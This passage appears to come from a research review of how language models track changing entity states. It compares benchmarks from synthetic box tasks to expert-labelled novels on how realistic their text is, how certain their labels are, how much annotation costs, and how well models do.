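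The models nevertheless rank in almost the same order on both kinds of text. For the 13 models with full results on both, the rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scores on template facts therefore seem to predict well which models will do better on novels, though not how well they will do. Some of the agreement may come from a general ability to handle long texts.

Distractors caused many of the mistakes on the template facts. When the correct answer had not changed since the previous chunk, the models gave a new, wrong answer in 32% of cases on average. The boxes task has little unrelated text, so it would hardly reveal this weakness.

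### Realism and the certainty of labels

| Setting | Who wrote the words | Main differences from web text | Certainty of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes task | A program | Only commands; the state matters for nearly every question | Exact |
| Tidying stories | A program | One kind of scene, four places, nothing unsaid | Exact |
| Alchemy | Crowd workers | Very small vocabulary, short commands | Exact record, with a few vague or mistaken instructions |
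| ExploreToM stories | A language model | Probably more predictable than human writing | A reader's answers matched 89% of labels |
| PragWorld | Programs, language models and researchers | Short conversations with yes-or-no questions | Two authors agreed, in some cases on a convention |
| ProPara | Crowd workers | Short paragraphs about processes | Average agreement of 0.67 on locations |
| Novels | Novelists | Fiction only | Experts checked selected questions |

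More realistic text usually has less certain labels, but not always. The tidying stories read better than the boxes text, and their labels are just as certain because the program allows only moves and the text states every one. But measured by vocabulary and sentence variety, the stories are barely closer to web text than the boxes text is.

Reliable labels for novels are expensive. Kim, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the questions, then paid people who knew the books $17,400 to check and correct them. That is $20 for each of the 870 questions in the final set. The experts kept only 55% of the drafts, some after rewriting. The labels are reliable partly because the experts could drop questions with no clear answer, which isn't possible for a probe that reads the full state, since it needs a label for every fact, including the unclear ones.

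Some findings recur in almost every setting. Accuracy falls as the number of changes grows in tests using boxes, template facts and novels, and both people and small models do worse on more complex stories. Larger models in the same family usually do better, and changing the answer format can shift scores by tens of points. Estimates of the smallest model that can track entities vary widely, from 410 million parameters for choosing an answer about a tidying story to 13 billion, with extra code training, for tracking the contents of a box.

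These stories and novels have so far been used mainly to test models' answers. The evidence about how models store a state comes mostly from text generated from templates. Feng and colleagues did transfer their probes to rewritten stories, but nothing changes in those stories. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest looking inside models as they read narratives, to see whether they use the same lookup as in the boxes task or a different method.
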